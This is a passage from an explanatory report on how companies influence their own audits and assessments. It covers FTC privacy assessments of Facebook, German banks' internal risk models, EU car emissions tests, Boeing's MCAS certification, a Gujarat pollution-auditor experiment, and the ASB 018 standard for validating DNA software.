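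In June 2017 the FTC asked much the same question about the next assessment. Facebook replied that in 2015 it had added a control specifically for acquisitions, and that PwC had tested its process for assessing acquisitions, as well as its privacy controls wherever it applied them to an acquired company. It said that independent companies "sometimes made use of" these controls, and that PwC tested them when that happened. PwC's very short letter confirmed that Facebook's description of the process matched the one in PwC's report, and that PwC had tested the controls as the report described. Facebook also listed four acquisitions that it hadn't reported to the FTC, because it had concluded that they didn't affect its obligations.

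This resembles the bank that commissions an audit of only its nine sound branches, except that the FTC itself may have limited the scope of the assessment. If Facebook read the order correctly, the agency left independent subsidiaries out when it wrote the order and discovered the consequences three years later.

### What Hoofnagle and Gray wanted to change

Google's redacted 2012 assessment was 22 pages long. In *Assessing the FTC's Privacy Assessments* (2016), Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, asked how "such a short document" could account for everything Google did with information across its many products.

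Gray agrees, and blames the use of one set of criteria for search, email, YouTube and self-driving cars. Criteria that fit all of these have to be very abstract. She notes that the assessor described a company with 30,000 employees and 70 offices in 40 countries, then sorted all its user data into three categories. The most recent Google assessment she read excluded Motorola, a phone maker Google had bought, for more than a year after the purchase. The first Google assessment covered a period in which the FTC was investigating the company for tracking users of Apple's Safari browser, but the public version doesn't mention that.

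Gray suggests that the FTC could refuse attestations, but she also says that a properly designed attestation with enough detail would look very much like an audit. Most of her proposals therefore concern what the assessor should examine. She proposes a separate assessment for each product line and a map of where personal data comes from and where it goes. Assessors would check whether users had really understood and agreed to what the company did, and compare its conduct with all its public promises about privacy, including those outside its official policy. They would also report violations that had already come to light.

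Gray thinks the FTC could have demanded much of this without rewriting the orders. For example, criteria that don't call for a data map arguably fail the completeness requirement in the accountants' own test of suitability. That gave the FTC a good argument, but PwC had little reason to raise it, and the FTC, a small agency, would have needed expertise in auditing standards to notice it.

Her more ambitious proposals are about who controls the work. The FTC could hire and direct the assessors at the company's expense, send them written expectations in advance, publish the reports with fewer redactions, and state clearly that a favourable assessment doesn't protect a company from enforcement. Some of these ideas already had a precedent in a 2017 case, in which the FTC alleged that Upromise, a company under an earlier privacy order, had submitted assessments that were too narrow. The agency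 then obtained the right to approve in advance the assessor and the scope and design of the assessment.

Gray worked from public documents, so some of what she couldn't find may have been redacted. She is generally careful to say only that the assessments "do not appear" to cover something. Her claim that the companies chose their own criteria is better supported, because PwC's opinions and Facebook's letters confirm it.

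### A pass in 2017 and a failure in 2019

In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of more than 80 million Facebook users through a personality quiz that an outside developer ran on Facebook's platform. Facebook had known about the transfer since 2015, yet PwC had passed Facebook's privacy controls for the period from February 2015 to February 2017.

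This embarrassing result could have several explanations, though critics took it as proof that the assessments were empty. Perhaps none of the nine assertions covered what developers did with data once they had it, in which case the criteria were inadequate. Or perhaps Facebook had a control for this and PwC's sample missed the failure, or Facebook never told PwC about the incident. In those cases the evidence was inadequate, and an assessor with much better criteria might have missed the failure too. PwC may also have known about the transfer and considered it immaterial.

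Other facts about PwC make it harder to blame the criteria alone. Gray mentions that in 2011 the US regulator of company auditors reported serious problems in more than a third of the PwC financial audits it had inspected, including excessive reliance on what management said. Financial audits have detailed external standards, so letting clients write the criteria can't have caused this weakness. Facebook also chose PwC as its assessor. The Daily Herald quoted William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, as saying of the whole arrangement that "we've been trying to do it on the cheap".

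Two years later PwC reached the opposite conclusion. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* describes PwC's report for 2017 to February 2019, submitted to Facebook in June 2019. PwC said it could not complete the assessment, but that if it had, it would have found that Facebook's controls were not effective enough to give reasonable assurance. Facebook hadn't properly authorised the developers who built products on its platform, had mismanaged privacy training, and hadn't properly vetted new products and features. PwC also wrote that Facebook's control for privacy incidents, including misuse of data by third parties, "was not appropriately designed and implemented".

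This counts against the strongest version of the criticism, because a company that writes its own criteria can still fail. The word "designed" shows that PwC could find a control inadequate even if it worked as intended.

But PwC said so more than a year after the scandal, while the FTC was investigating Facebook and Congress had already questioned its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. By then, a third clean two-year opinion would have been hard to defend. The 2019 report is therefore weak evidence that such an assessment would reveal a problem before journalists did. If the incident control was already badly designed in 2017, PwC should have objected in that year's report. If it wasn't, either Facebook later changed the control or PwC began to expect more of it. The public version of the 2017 report doesn't describe the controls and tests in enough detail to tell which of these happened.

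Earlier evidence also favours PwC, whose first assessment of Facebook gave the FTC some useful information. Facebook had for years given some phone and device makers special access to its data, including information from users' friends who thought they had blocked such sharing. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that the assessment, which the FTC received in 2013, included a caveat about these device makers alongside its favourable overall opinion. MLex concludes that the FTC can't say nobody warned it.

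### What the 2019 order changed

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order, and accepted a new one. The FTC (2019) announced that future assessments would have to rest on the assessor's "independent fact-gathering, sampling, and testing". Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), no finding may rely primarily on assertions or attestations by Facebook's management. The assessor must identify gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, list the evidence behind each finding and explain why that evidence is sufficient. An assessor also can't withhold documents from the FTC by calling them confidential.

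Facebook still selects and pays the assessor, but the FTC must approve its choice for each assessment. According to the FTC's announcement, the agency could also remove the assessor, but the order explicitly grants only the right of approval, which at least lets the FTC reject the same assessor for the next assessment. Facebook can dismiss an assessor only if most members of a new committee of independent directors agree.

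The FTC also dealt with the question it had raised in 2015. For the privacy programme and the assessments, the order defines the company as Facebook and WhatsApp. That definition doesn't name Instagram, but *FTC Announces Record-Breaking Facebook Settlement Order*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, describes the programme as covering both WhatsApp and Instagram.

These changes deal mostly with evidence and the choice of assessor, but some also affect the criteria. The order is much more specific than its predecessor about what a privacy programme must contain. For example, Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch, and must have outside developers certify each year that they follow its rules. If a new product poses a material privacy risk, Facebook must also record any safeguards it knew of but didn't adopt, explain why, and give the assessor a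 copy. Seeing the rejected options helps an assessor notice when a company has chosen the easiest one.

Facebook still has a lot of control over the standard because it carries out the risk assessment and designs the safeguards for the risks it finds. The assessor's duty to look for gaps should allow it to go beyond Facebook's list, but how far it goes depends on its judgement and persistence. The Hill reported that privacy groups and lawmakers from both parties thought the settlement was weak because it created a "paper trail" without changing Facebook's business model. The FTC's two Democratic commissioners voted against the settlement.

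A later state case suggests that the FTC had good reason to limit reliance on management's statements. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports that a jury found Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, had wilfully lied 26 times, including about data privacy and an outside investigation of app developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. However, the jury considered what Meta had told the public, not what it had told its assessors.

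### The first assessment under the new order

The new order took effect in April 2020. Facebook replaced PwC with Protiviti, a consulting firm, whose first assessment covered six months from October 2020 and ran to 230 pages. Swift obtained part of it through a public records request and reported on it in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* (2021). Protiviti said it had not relied on management's assertions. It also said it had based its evaluation on principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body, so the benchmark came at least partly from outside Facebook.

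Protiviti found the programme's structure "logical and appropriately comprehensive", with the key foundations in place, but it also found "gaps and weaknesses" that required substantial additional work and investment. Facebook (2021) put the achievements first in its covering letter to the FTC, calling the order a "watershed moment". It also acknowledged the gaps and listed three broad areas for improvement, including making its privacy staff more independent of the teams they oversee.

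Protiviti's report is more critical than PwC's from 2017, but the new rules may not be the reason. Protiviti was a different assessor, and it was examining a six-month-old programme that Facebook had rebuilt from scratch. Nobody expected the programme to be complete, and Facebook had predicted that more work would be necessary. A harsh assessment of a mature programme would be better evidence that the rules had made a difference.

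Outsiders also can't check much of the work. Swift (2021), in *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, found that the redactions covered the weaknesses, how many documents Protiviti had read and how many people it had interviewed. Meta said that the FTC had decided on the redactions, with input from the company and the assessor, to protect confidential commercial information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, the agency generally has to accept a company's view of what is confidential unless it can show that the company doesn't treat the information that way.

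One sentence that survived concerns the kind of outside app that had supplied Cambridge Analytica with data. Protiviti tested whether these apps could operate only within "the bounds described by technical documentation, engineering teams, and the Platform Terms". The Platform Terms are Facebook's own rules for developers. Even if Protiviti gathered its evidence independently, it tested the apps against limits that Facebook had set. An app could collect too much data and still pass if those terms allowed it. Alan Butler, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, made a broader complaint, telling Swift that "Facebook gets to write its own rules".

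### The dispute over changing the order again

The FTC acted on Protiviti's findings, though it appears not to have acted on PwC's caveat in 2013. In May 2023 it proposed to tighten the order. MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions* reports that the agency cited "several gaps and weaknesses" found by the assessor, along with coding errors in Messenger Kids, an app for children, that had let children talk to people their parents hadn't approved. Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*, a law firm's commentary, infers that many of the FTC's other allegations, most of which the agency redacted, came from Protiviti's report.

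Under the proposal, Meta could not use minors' data to target advertising. It also could not launch any new product or service until an assessor had confirmed that its privacy programme had no weaknesses. A critical report would therefore have far more serious consequences than it does now, and a clean one would be so valuable that Meta would be more tempted to influence the assessment's scope and criteria.

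Meta (2024) opposed the changes in a 179-page response, and the two sides have since argued mostly about who has the power to make them. In January 2025, the FTC rejected Meta's objections to the agency's authority in *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025). Swift (2025), in *US FTC says it has authority to modify Meta 2020 privacy settlement*, noted that the incoming chair, Andrew Ferguson, agreed the FTC had this power, but that any new sanctions might still be years away.

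Meta had meanwhile asked Timothy Kelly, a federal judge in Washington, to stop the FTC, and he had ruled that he lacked jurisdiction. An appeals court reversed his decision in May 2025 and sent the case back to him, as Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025) reported. In April 2026 the government asked him to reject Meta's renewed attempt to block the changes. MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026) reports that the government argued Meta had settled knowing that the FTC can modify its own orders. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that Meta's lawyer has told the judge that only his court has jurisdiction over the settlement. While the dispute continues, the proposed restrictions are not in force, and assessors still work under the terms that Facebook accepted in 2019.

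## How large is the effect in industries where it has been measured?

Researchers have compared what banks, carmakers and factories reported with independent evidence of whether borrowers repaid their loans, how much fuel cars burned, and what came out of factory chimneys. Nobody has an independent measurement of how well Facebook protected its users' privacy, so nobody can say how far PwC's favourable opinions were from the truth. Aircraft certification has no comparable figure either, but official investigators examined one of Boeing's assumptions in detail after two crashes showed that it was wrong.

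### Banks that model their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that the owners absorb losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Capital is expensive, and banks generally want to hold less of it than regulators would like. Under Basel I (1988), the first international agreement on bank capital, regulators sorted loans into a few broad classes and set a fixed capital requirement for each. This gave banks a reason to pick the riskiest loans in each class, because those loans paid more interest but required no extra capital.

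Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, tried to fix this by letting banks estimate the risk of each borrower with their own statistical models. The most important estimate is the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower will default within a year. A formula set by regulators turns the PD into a capital requirement. Banks could therefore affect their capital requirements through how they measured risk, but supervisors had to approve every model, and a bank had to show it had already used the model internally for at least three years.

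In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) tested the results with the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, for 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 large ones adopted internal models. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years each of these banks could have some loans under an internal model and others still under the standard approach. The bank's own estimates of the probability of default (PDs) determined the capital required for the first group. The bank also had to report PDs for the second group, but they did not affect its capital requirement.

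The banks predicted that an average of 1.8% of the loans under internal models would default each year, but the actual rate varied from 2.1% to 3.0%. For loans under the standard approach, where nothing depended on their forecast, the same banks predicted 2.6%, and the actual rate varied from 1.9% to 2.6%.

These averages could mislead if the two sets contained different kinds of borrower. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at firms that had loans from two of these banks in the same year, one under an internal model and one under the standard approach. Both banks were estimating the same probability of default (PD), because a firm that defaults on one loan normally counts as in default on all of them. PDs were 22% to 29% lower where they affected capital requirements. At the median PD of 0.38%, correcting an error of that size would raise the capital requirement from €5.19 to between €5.85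 and €6.09 per €100 of unsecured lending.

The errors were largest for the borrowers that looked safest. The capital formula is steepest there, so a small reduction in the PD saves the most capital. Behn and colleagues divided the loans under internal models into four equal groups:

| PD reported by the bank | Actual defaults compared with reported PD | Capital required per €100, using reported PDs | Capital required per €100, using actual defaults |
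|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Using actual default rates would have raised the requirement for the unsecured part of these loans by about €34.7 billion, or 76%. This rough estimate includes every source of error, not only the banks' incentives. The gap of 22% to 29% is a better estimate of what happened when the forecasts began to matter, since it compares forecasts for the same firm at the same time.

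The shortfall appeared in every year, including the recovery, and the same banks' other loans didn't show it. The financial crisis alone therefore doesn't seem to explain it, although a model built on data from good years will miss a recession. Estimated probabilities of default (PDs) on existing loans did not change significantly when those loans moved to the new system, which doesn't fit well with the possibility that banks won early approval for models that were already too optimistic. The problem came mainly from new lending. PDs for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, than PDs for loans made in the year before it.

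A more innocent explanation is the winner's curse. If several banks assess a firm honestly and the most optimistic one wins its business, the estimates in the register will tend to be too low. Behn and colleagues can't exclude this, but they found that banks charged more interest on the loans under internal models (8.8% on average, against 7.9%), whereas a bank that honestly overrated a borrower would probably charge it less. The interest figures are weaker than the study's best evidence, because the researchers had to infer them from repayment patterns and company accounts for a small part of the sample, and a bank may charge more for reasons other than risk. Banks with less spare capital, which had more to gain, also reported lower PDs for the same firm in the same year, and this is harder to attribute to honest error.

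All of this could happen without fraud, and Behn and colleagues don't allege any. PDs depend partly on judgements, such as how good a firm's management is, so a loan officer who hears that a customer's best manager is leaving may not record it. Supervisors would have struggled to notice because they checked one model at a time, had data on far fewer defaults than the researchers did, and couldn't see the interest rates. Behn and colleagues doubt that models written by supervisors would have solved the problem, since banks would have adapted to those too.

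The Basel Committee, the body of central banks and supervisors that writes the international rules, later restricted internal models. The main limit in its *High-level summary of Basel III reforms* (2017) is an output floor. Once it is fully phased in, a bank's risk-weighted assets (its assets scaled by their estimated risk) can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. The reforms also set a minimum probability of default of 0.05% for companies and restricted how banks can model loans to large companies.

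Under the standard approach, an unsecured loan of €100 to a company without a credit rating requires €8 of capital, so a floor of 72.5% would be €5.80. For the safest group in the German table, that would triple the requirement and bring it close to the €6.10 that actual defaults imply. But the floor applies to a bank's total, so the bank can offset very low figures on some loans with higher figures on others. The minimum PD would make little difference, because the average PD in the safest group was already 0.06%.

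The floor was in effect in around 80% of the 27 member jurisdictions by the end of September 2025, according to the Basel Committee. *Basel III reforms expected to lift large bank capital requirements by 2.1%* reports that the final reforms would raise minimum required capital by an estimated 2.1% across 84 large international banks. The US Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalise its version at the start of December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). CFi.CN's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026) reports that the Fed's March proposal would lower capital requirements by about 5%, whereas an earlier version might have raised them by 20%.

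### Carmakers and the conditions of the test

A laboratory test determines the official carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions figure for every new car model sold in the European Union. Manufacturers have to meet EU targets for the average emissions of their new cars, so a few grams per kilometre can be worth a lot of money. Until 2017 the test was the New European Driving Cycle. Its rules fixed the car's speeds but left manufacturers considerable freedom over the vehicle and the conditions. A manufacturer could legally test a lightly equipped version on tyres with low rolling resistance, keep the laboratory at the warm end of the permitted range, and start with a fully charged battery. It was therefore choosing part of the test's scope (which car) and part of its method.

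The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has used fuel consumption reported by drivers to track the gap between official and on-road emissions for cars built since 2001. *CO2 emissions from cars in the EU 14% higher than manufacturers claim* (Russel, 2024) describes the latest round, which used figures that German owners of more than 160,000 cars had entered on an online platform.

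The gap between official and on-road emissions was below 10% at the start of the series. It grew under the old test to 38%, the figure in Automotive World's *Europe’s growing fuel economy chasm*. With a 38% gap, a car with an official figure of 120 grams per kilometre would emit about 166 on the road.

Drivers explain some of the gap between fuel use in the test and on the road. They speed, carry luggage and run the air conditioning, and people who log every tank of fuel may not be typical. But these effects would have to grow steadily for many years to explain why the gap kept growing. Changes in the cars are a better alternative explanation. An engine that switches off when the car stops saves more fuel in a test with a lot of standing still than on a motorway, so the gap could widen even if manufacturers never altered the test conditions.

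The newer test, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), has a longer and faster driving cycle and stricter rules about the test vehicle and conditions. The gap was 8% for 2018, the first full year after its introduction. Drivers and roads can't have changed enough to produce such a drop. But regulators made the driving cycle more realistic at the same time as they reduced manufacturers' latitude, so the difference between 38% and 8% is at best an upper limit on the effect of that latitude.

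By 2022 the gap had grown again, to 14.1% (ICCT, 2024), a relative increase of about 80% (newmobility.news, *ICCT*, 2024). Manufacturers may have learned how to do well in the new test, but a change in the mix of cars or in how people drive could also explain the increase.

Better data now come from meters that record fuel use and distance, which new cars have had to carry since 2021. The European Commission must use these readings to check whether official values remain representative, according to the European Environment Agency. The Commission says national authorities must also test cars already on the road to verify the official figures. The ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (2026), the organisation's first analysis of the meter readings, covers about 8 million cars. It puts the average gap for petrol and diesel cars at about 20% in 2023, as EVMagz reports. This figure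 and the earlier 14% come from different sources, so the difference between them doesn't show a jump in a single year. The new figure does suggest that the volunteers in the older series were not exaggerating.

The meters still can't separate the effects of the manufacturer's choices from those of the driver's. *Towards zero CO2 emissions*, an EU Joint Research Centre study of 7.7 million cars, looks for technical and behavioural causes of the variation in on-road emissions.

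The gap is far larger for plug-in hybrids, which can run on either petrol or a battery. On average, they emit about five times their official CO₂ value, according to electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026). The campaign group Transport & Environment found a similar gap in data from 800,000 cars. Irish Examiner's *Plug-in hybrids pollute almost as much as petrol cars, report finds* reports that the group's ratio of real to official emissions rose from 3.5 in 2021 to 4.9 in 2023.

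A plug-in hybrid's official emissions value depends heavily on the utility factor, the share of driving that EU rules assume will be electric, so most of the gap between official and real-world emissions should not be attributed to manufacturers' latitude in the laboratory. If a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on petrol and nothing on its battery, an assumed electric share of 80% gives it an official value of 30 grams. If owners actually drive 30% of their distance on electricity, it emits 105 grams, or 3.5 times as much, even though the laboratory measured everything correctly.

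Public authorities wrote that assumption, so having an outsider set the standard does not guarantee a good one. The EU at least has the data to correct it, and Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* describes updates scheduled for 2025 and 2027. It also reports that carmakers want the EU to ignore the problem. If they succeed, they will have influenced the standard through politics rather than through the test.

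In 2015, it emerged that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised when a car was being tested and switched the emission controls fully on only then. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. The CO₂ gap would exist even without this fraud, which concerned a different pollutant.

### Boeing's assumption about pilots

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the design of every airliner built in the United States, but it doesn't have the staff to check everything itself, so it delegates much of the work. Boeing holds an Organization Designation Authorization, under which the FAA decides which checks to keep and employees paid and managed by Boeing carry out the rest on the FAA's behalf. The FAA writes the safety rules, but Boeing proposes how to show that a new design complies, and its proposals contain assumptions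 that the rules don't settle.

One such assumption concerned MCAS, a flight-control system on the 737 MAX that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. Engineers grade each possible failure by its likely consequences. The more serious the grade, the rarer the failure must be and the more backup the system usually needs. The grade depends partly on how pilots would respond, because a malfunction that may be harmless if they correct it within seconds can destroy the aircraft if it confuses them.

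Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and counteract it quickly. FAA guidance allowed four seconds for a response. On this basis Boeing graded an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", which is two steps below "catastrophic", and the system could rely on a single sensor.

Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by reproducing the nose-down movement but not the sensor fault that would cause it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, pointed out in 2019 that the test pilots therefore didn't face the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off. The crews of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019 faced several of those warnings at once. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

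Boeing had some evidence against its assumption. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the outcome catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about this.

The FAA was also badly placed to question the assumption. An international panel of aviation authorities reviewed the certification in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's proposals properly. The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. BNN Bloomberg's *How a dumbed down calculation helped Boeing certify 737 Max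 jet* quotes the panel's finding that the FAA's certification staff had "very few" experts in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines.

The 346 deaths do not measure the effect of letting a company supply its own assumptions, because there were too many other causes. The four-second figure was in the FAA's own guidance. Boeing withheld evidence, which is a different failing from choosing a poor criterion. On the Lion Air aircraft, a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor. There is also no comparison group of similar aircraft that the FAA certified without delegation, and many airliners certified with delegation have flown safely for decades. AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that the panel thought that with enough FAA oversight, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety". The case does show only that a single assumption about human behaviour lowered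 the grade of a failure, which permitted a weaker design, and that people who checked the design against that grade had no reason to object.

The FAA has since taken back some of the delegated work and returned part of it. In November 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, which confirm that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue them again for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. Neither decision affects the assumptions behind a design, because a certificate only compares the aircraft with the approved design.

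Under a law Congress passed in December 2020, the FAA may not delegate the review of a safety assessment for critical features of an airliner's design until it has itself validated any underlying assumptions about human factors. Boeing can still propose such assumptions, but its employees can't be the only people who examine them. Boeing keeps its wider authorisation, which the FAA renewed in 2025 for three years.

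### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. The factory has no say in the emission limits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers and the regulator changed almost everything else about the audits.

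The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, and lasted two years. About half, the control group, continued to choose and pay their auditors. They paid around 24,000 rupees per audit, less than the measurements would usually cost, so presumably many auditors were not taking all of them.

For the other half, chosen at random, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

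Late in the second year, the researchers ran the same backchecks on a sample of control plants. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors had reported that 93% of the control plants were within the limit and that 73% were just within it, at 75% to 100% of the permitted level. The backchecks found that 59% of plants were over the limit and only 19% were just under it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

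At the plants with assigned auditors, this false reporting fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at the same time, and the same firm reported more readings as compliant at the plants that paid it, so the improvement wasn't due to better auditors joining the scheme.

Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group. This is a moderate reduction relative to how widely readings vary between plants. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by noting that the regulator rarely cut off the power to a plant slightly over a limit but often took severe action against one that was ten times over, so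 the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report.

The result for pollution is less secure than the result for reporting. Part of it comes from a few control plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped such readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They had good reason to think the readings were genuine, since the same plants had polluted heavily before. About 30% of plants filed no audit in a typical year, but the researchers measured final pollution at plants whether or not they had filed.

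The experiment can't show which change helped most, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. Reported pollution at these plants jumped when auditors began earning bonuses for accuracy in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. Higher fees alone would probably have achieved little, since an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the backcheckers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

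The Gujarat reforms would not have helped if the factories had also controlled the limits. If they had set a particle limit that most plants already met, even honest auditors would have passed those plants, and the smoke would have been just as dirty. Duflo and colleagues considered a version of this possibility, because readings that cluster just below a limit could mean that industry had persuaded the regulator to set it there. The backchecks showed that the true readings did not cluster there, which ruled out this explanation.

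The German banks could not choose their supervisors or offer them repeat business in return for a favourable report, but their risk estimates were still too low because the banks supplied the models.

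## Does it help if a committee writes the standard?

Each German bank wrote its own models, so the supervisor was the only outsider who had to agree to a convenient assumption. A company on a standards committee has less freedom because it must agree on the wording with competitors, customers, academics and perhaps critics. It can't easily design the test to hide a weakness that only it has. But if most members share the weakness, or would prefer rules that leave their current practice alone, their agreement gives outsiders little reason to trust the standard.

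The most detailed evidence comes from a US standard for testing the software that crime laboratories use to interpret DNA. The EU's AI Act leaves far more to committees, but most of its standards aren't finished.

### What the DNA software does, and why courts care about testing it

A swab from a gun or a door handle often contains DNA from several people. Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how well a suspect's DNA fits such a mixture. An analyst enters the sample data, the suspect's profile and several settings, including an estimate of how many people contributed. The program produces a likelihood ratio, which compares two explanations of the data. A ratio of 1,000 might mean that the data are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect and two unknown people contributed than if three unknown people did. A ratio below 1 means the data are more probable if the suspect did not contribute.

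*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines the standard for testing this software. It reports that 91 US laboratories were using STRmix, one of the two leading programs, by March 2025, and that its makers counted more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide in which it had been used.

The developer tests the software first, and then each laboratory has to run its own tests before using it in real cases. The laboratory's tests, called internal validation, should establish which kinds of sample it can interpret reliably. Federal courts in California in 2024 and New York in 2025 excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested. Compliance with a standard can help prosecutors. In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), a federal court in Pennsylvania counted the software's compliance with the relevant standards,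 including this one, in favour of admitting the evidence.

Internal validation is closer to a self-assessment than to a third-party audit, because the laboratory examines how its own staff will use a product it has bought. Jin and colleagues call it an audit, using Birhane and colleagues' broad definition.

### Who wrote the standard

The standard is ASB 018, published in 2020 by the Standards Board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS). The AAFS created the board in 2015, after a National Academy of Sciences report criticised US forensic science and called for standards. A subcommittee of OSAC, a national body that promotes forensic standards, wrote the first draft, according to Promega's *OSAC for Forensic Science Update* (2021). The board's DNA committee then took it through to publication.

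The board must follow American National Standards Institute (ANSI) rules, which require "openness, balance, lack of dominance, due process, and consensus". Under ANSI's usual test of balance, no single interest category may hold a majority of the seats, or more than a third if the standard concerns safety. Forensic Magazine's *AAFS Publishes New Probabilistic Genotyping Standard* (2020) lists forensic scientists, the legal community, academia and manufacturers among the groups whose views the process considers. So laboratories and software makers could help write the rules for their own tests, but ANSI's requirements are meant to keep them from dominating.

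Outsiders could also comment on drafts. In a record of comments on one draft (AAFS, 2018), someone objects that the new wording still wouldn't bind laboratories that had already validated their software. The published edition, AAFS's *ANSI/ASB Standard 018* (2020), doesn't bind them either. They "are advised to review their validation" and to supplement it where necessary.

### How five validations could all comply

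Jin and colleagues asked whether a laboratory could follow the wording of ASB 018 and still miss the standard's goals. They collected the five validation reports they could find in a voluntary public repository, totaling more than 280 pages. Two came from New York City's medical examiner, and the others from the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, the Palm Beach County sheriff's office and the Maryland State Police. All five concerned versions of STRmix.

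They first extracted every instruction containing the word "shall" that applied to internal validation. When an instruction was ambiguous, they deliberately chose the most permissive reading and looked for a passage in each report that would satisfy it. Some of these readings ask for very little:

| What ASB 018 requires | What was enough on the permissive reading |
|---|---|
| "Sufficient studies" to address the variability in DNA testing, interpretation and user inputs | A test on at least two samples that captures one source of variability |
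| An evaluation of user inputs that vary from run to run | Any experiment that changes a user input |
| An evaluation of sample types and numbers, based on the intended use | A claim in the report that the samples suit the intended use |
| No internal validation beyond the conditions that developmental validation covered | Nothing, since the standard defines developmental validation broadly enough to include any internal validation |

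On these readings, all five reports complied. The researchers then worked out the standard's goals from its text and an accompanying factsheet, compared them with what the laboratories had done, and found gaps at all five stages of an audit: choosing the scope, setting the criteria, measuring performance, judging the results and reporting them.

### What the laboratories left untested

ASB 018 requires test samples to represent the range of real samples a laboratory intends to analyse, but it doesn't require the laboratory to state that range, and none of the five laboratories did. Readers therefore can't tell whether the samples were representative, and a laboratory can't fail the requirement unless it volunteers the evidence that it failed. For example, mixtures of DNA from relatives are common in casework and more likely to produce false matches because relatives share so much DNA. Colorado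 and Maryland made mixtures specifically to test this. The other three laboratories reported only "varying" amounts of shared DNA, which would describe almost any set of mixtures.

A larger problem is that an analyst in a real case has to estimate the number of contributors, and a wrong estimate can change the result a great deal. Palm Beach and Maryland gave the software the true number in their main tests of whether it could tell contributors from non-contributors. New York and Colorado used analysts' estimates, and in one of New York's validations the analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples. New York reported that several of the software's misses occurred in such samples.

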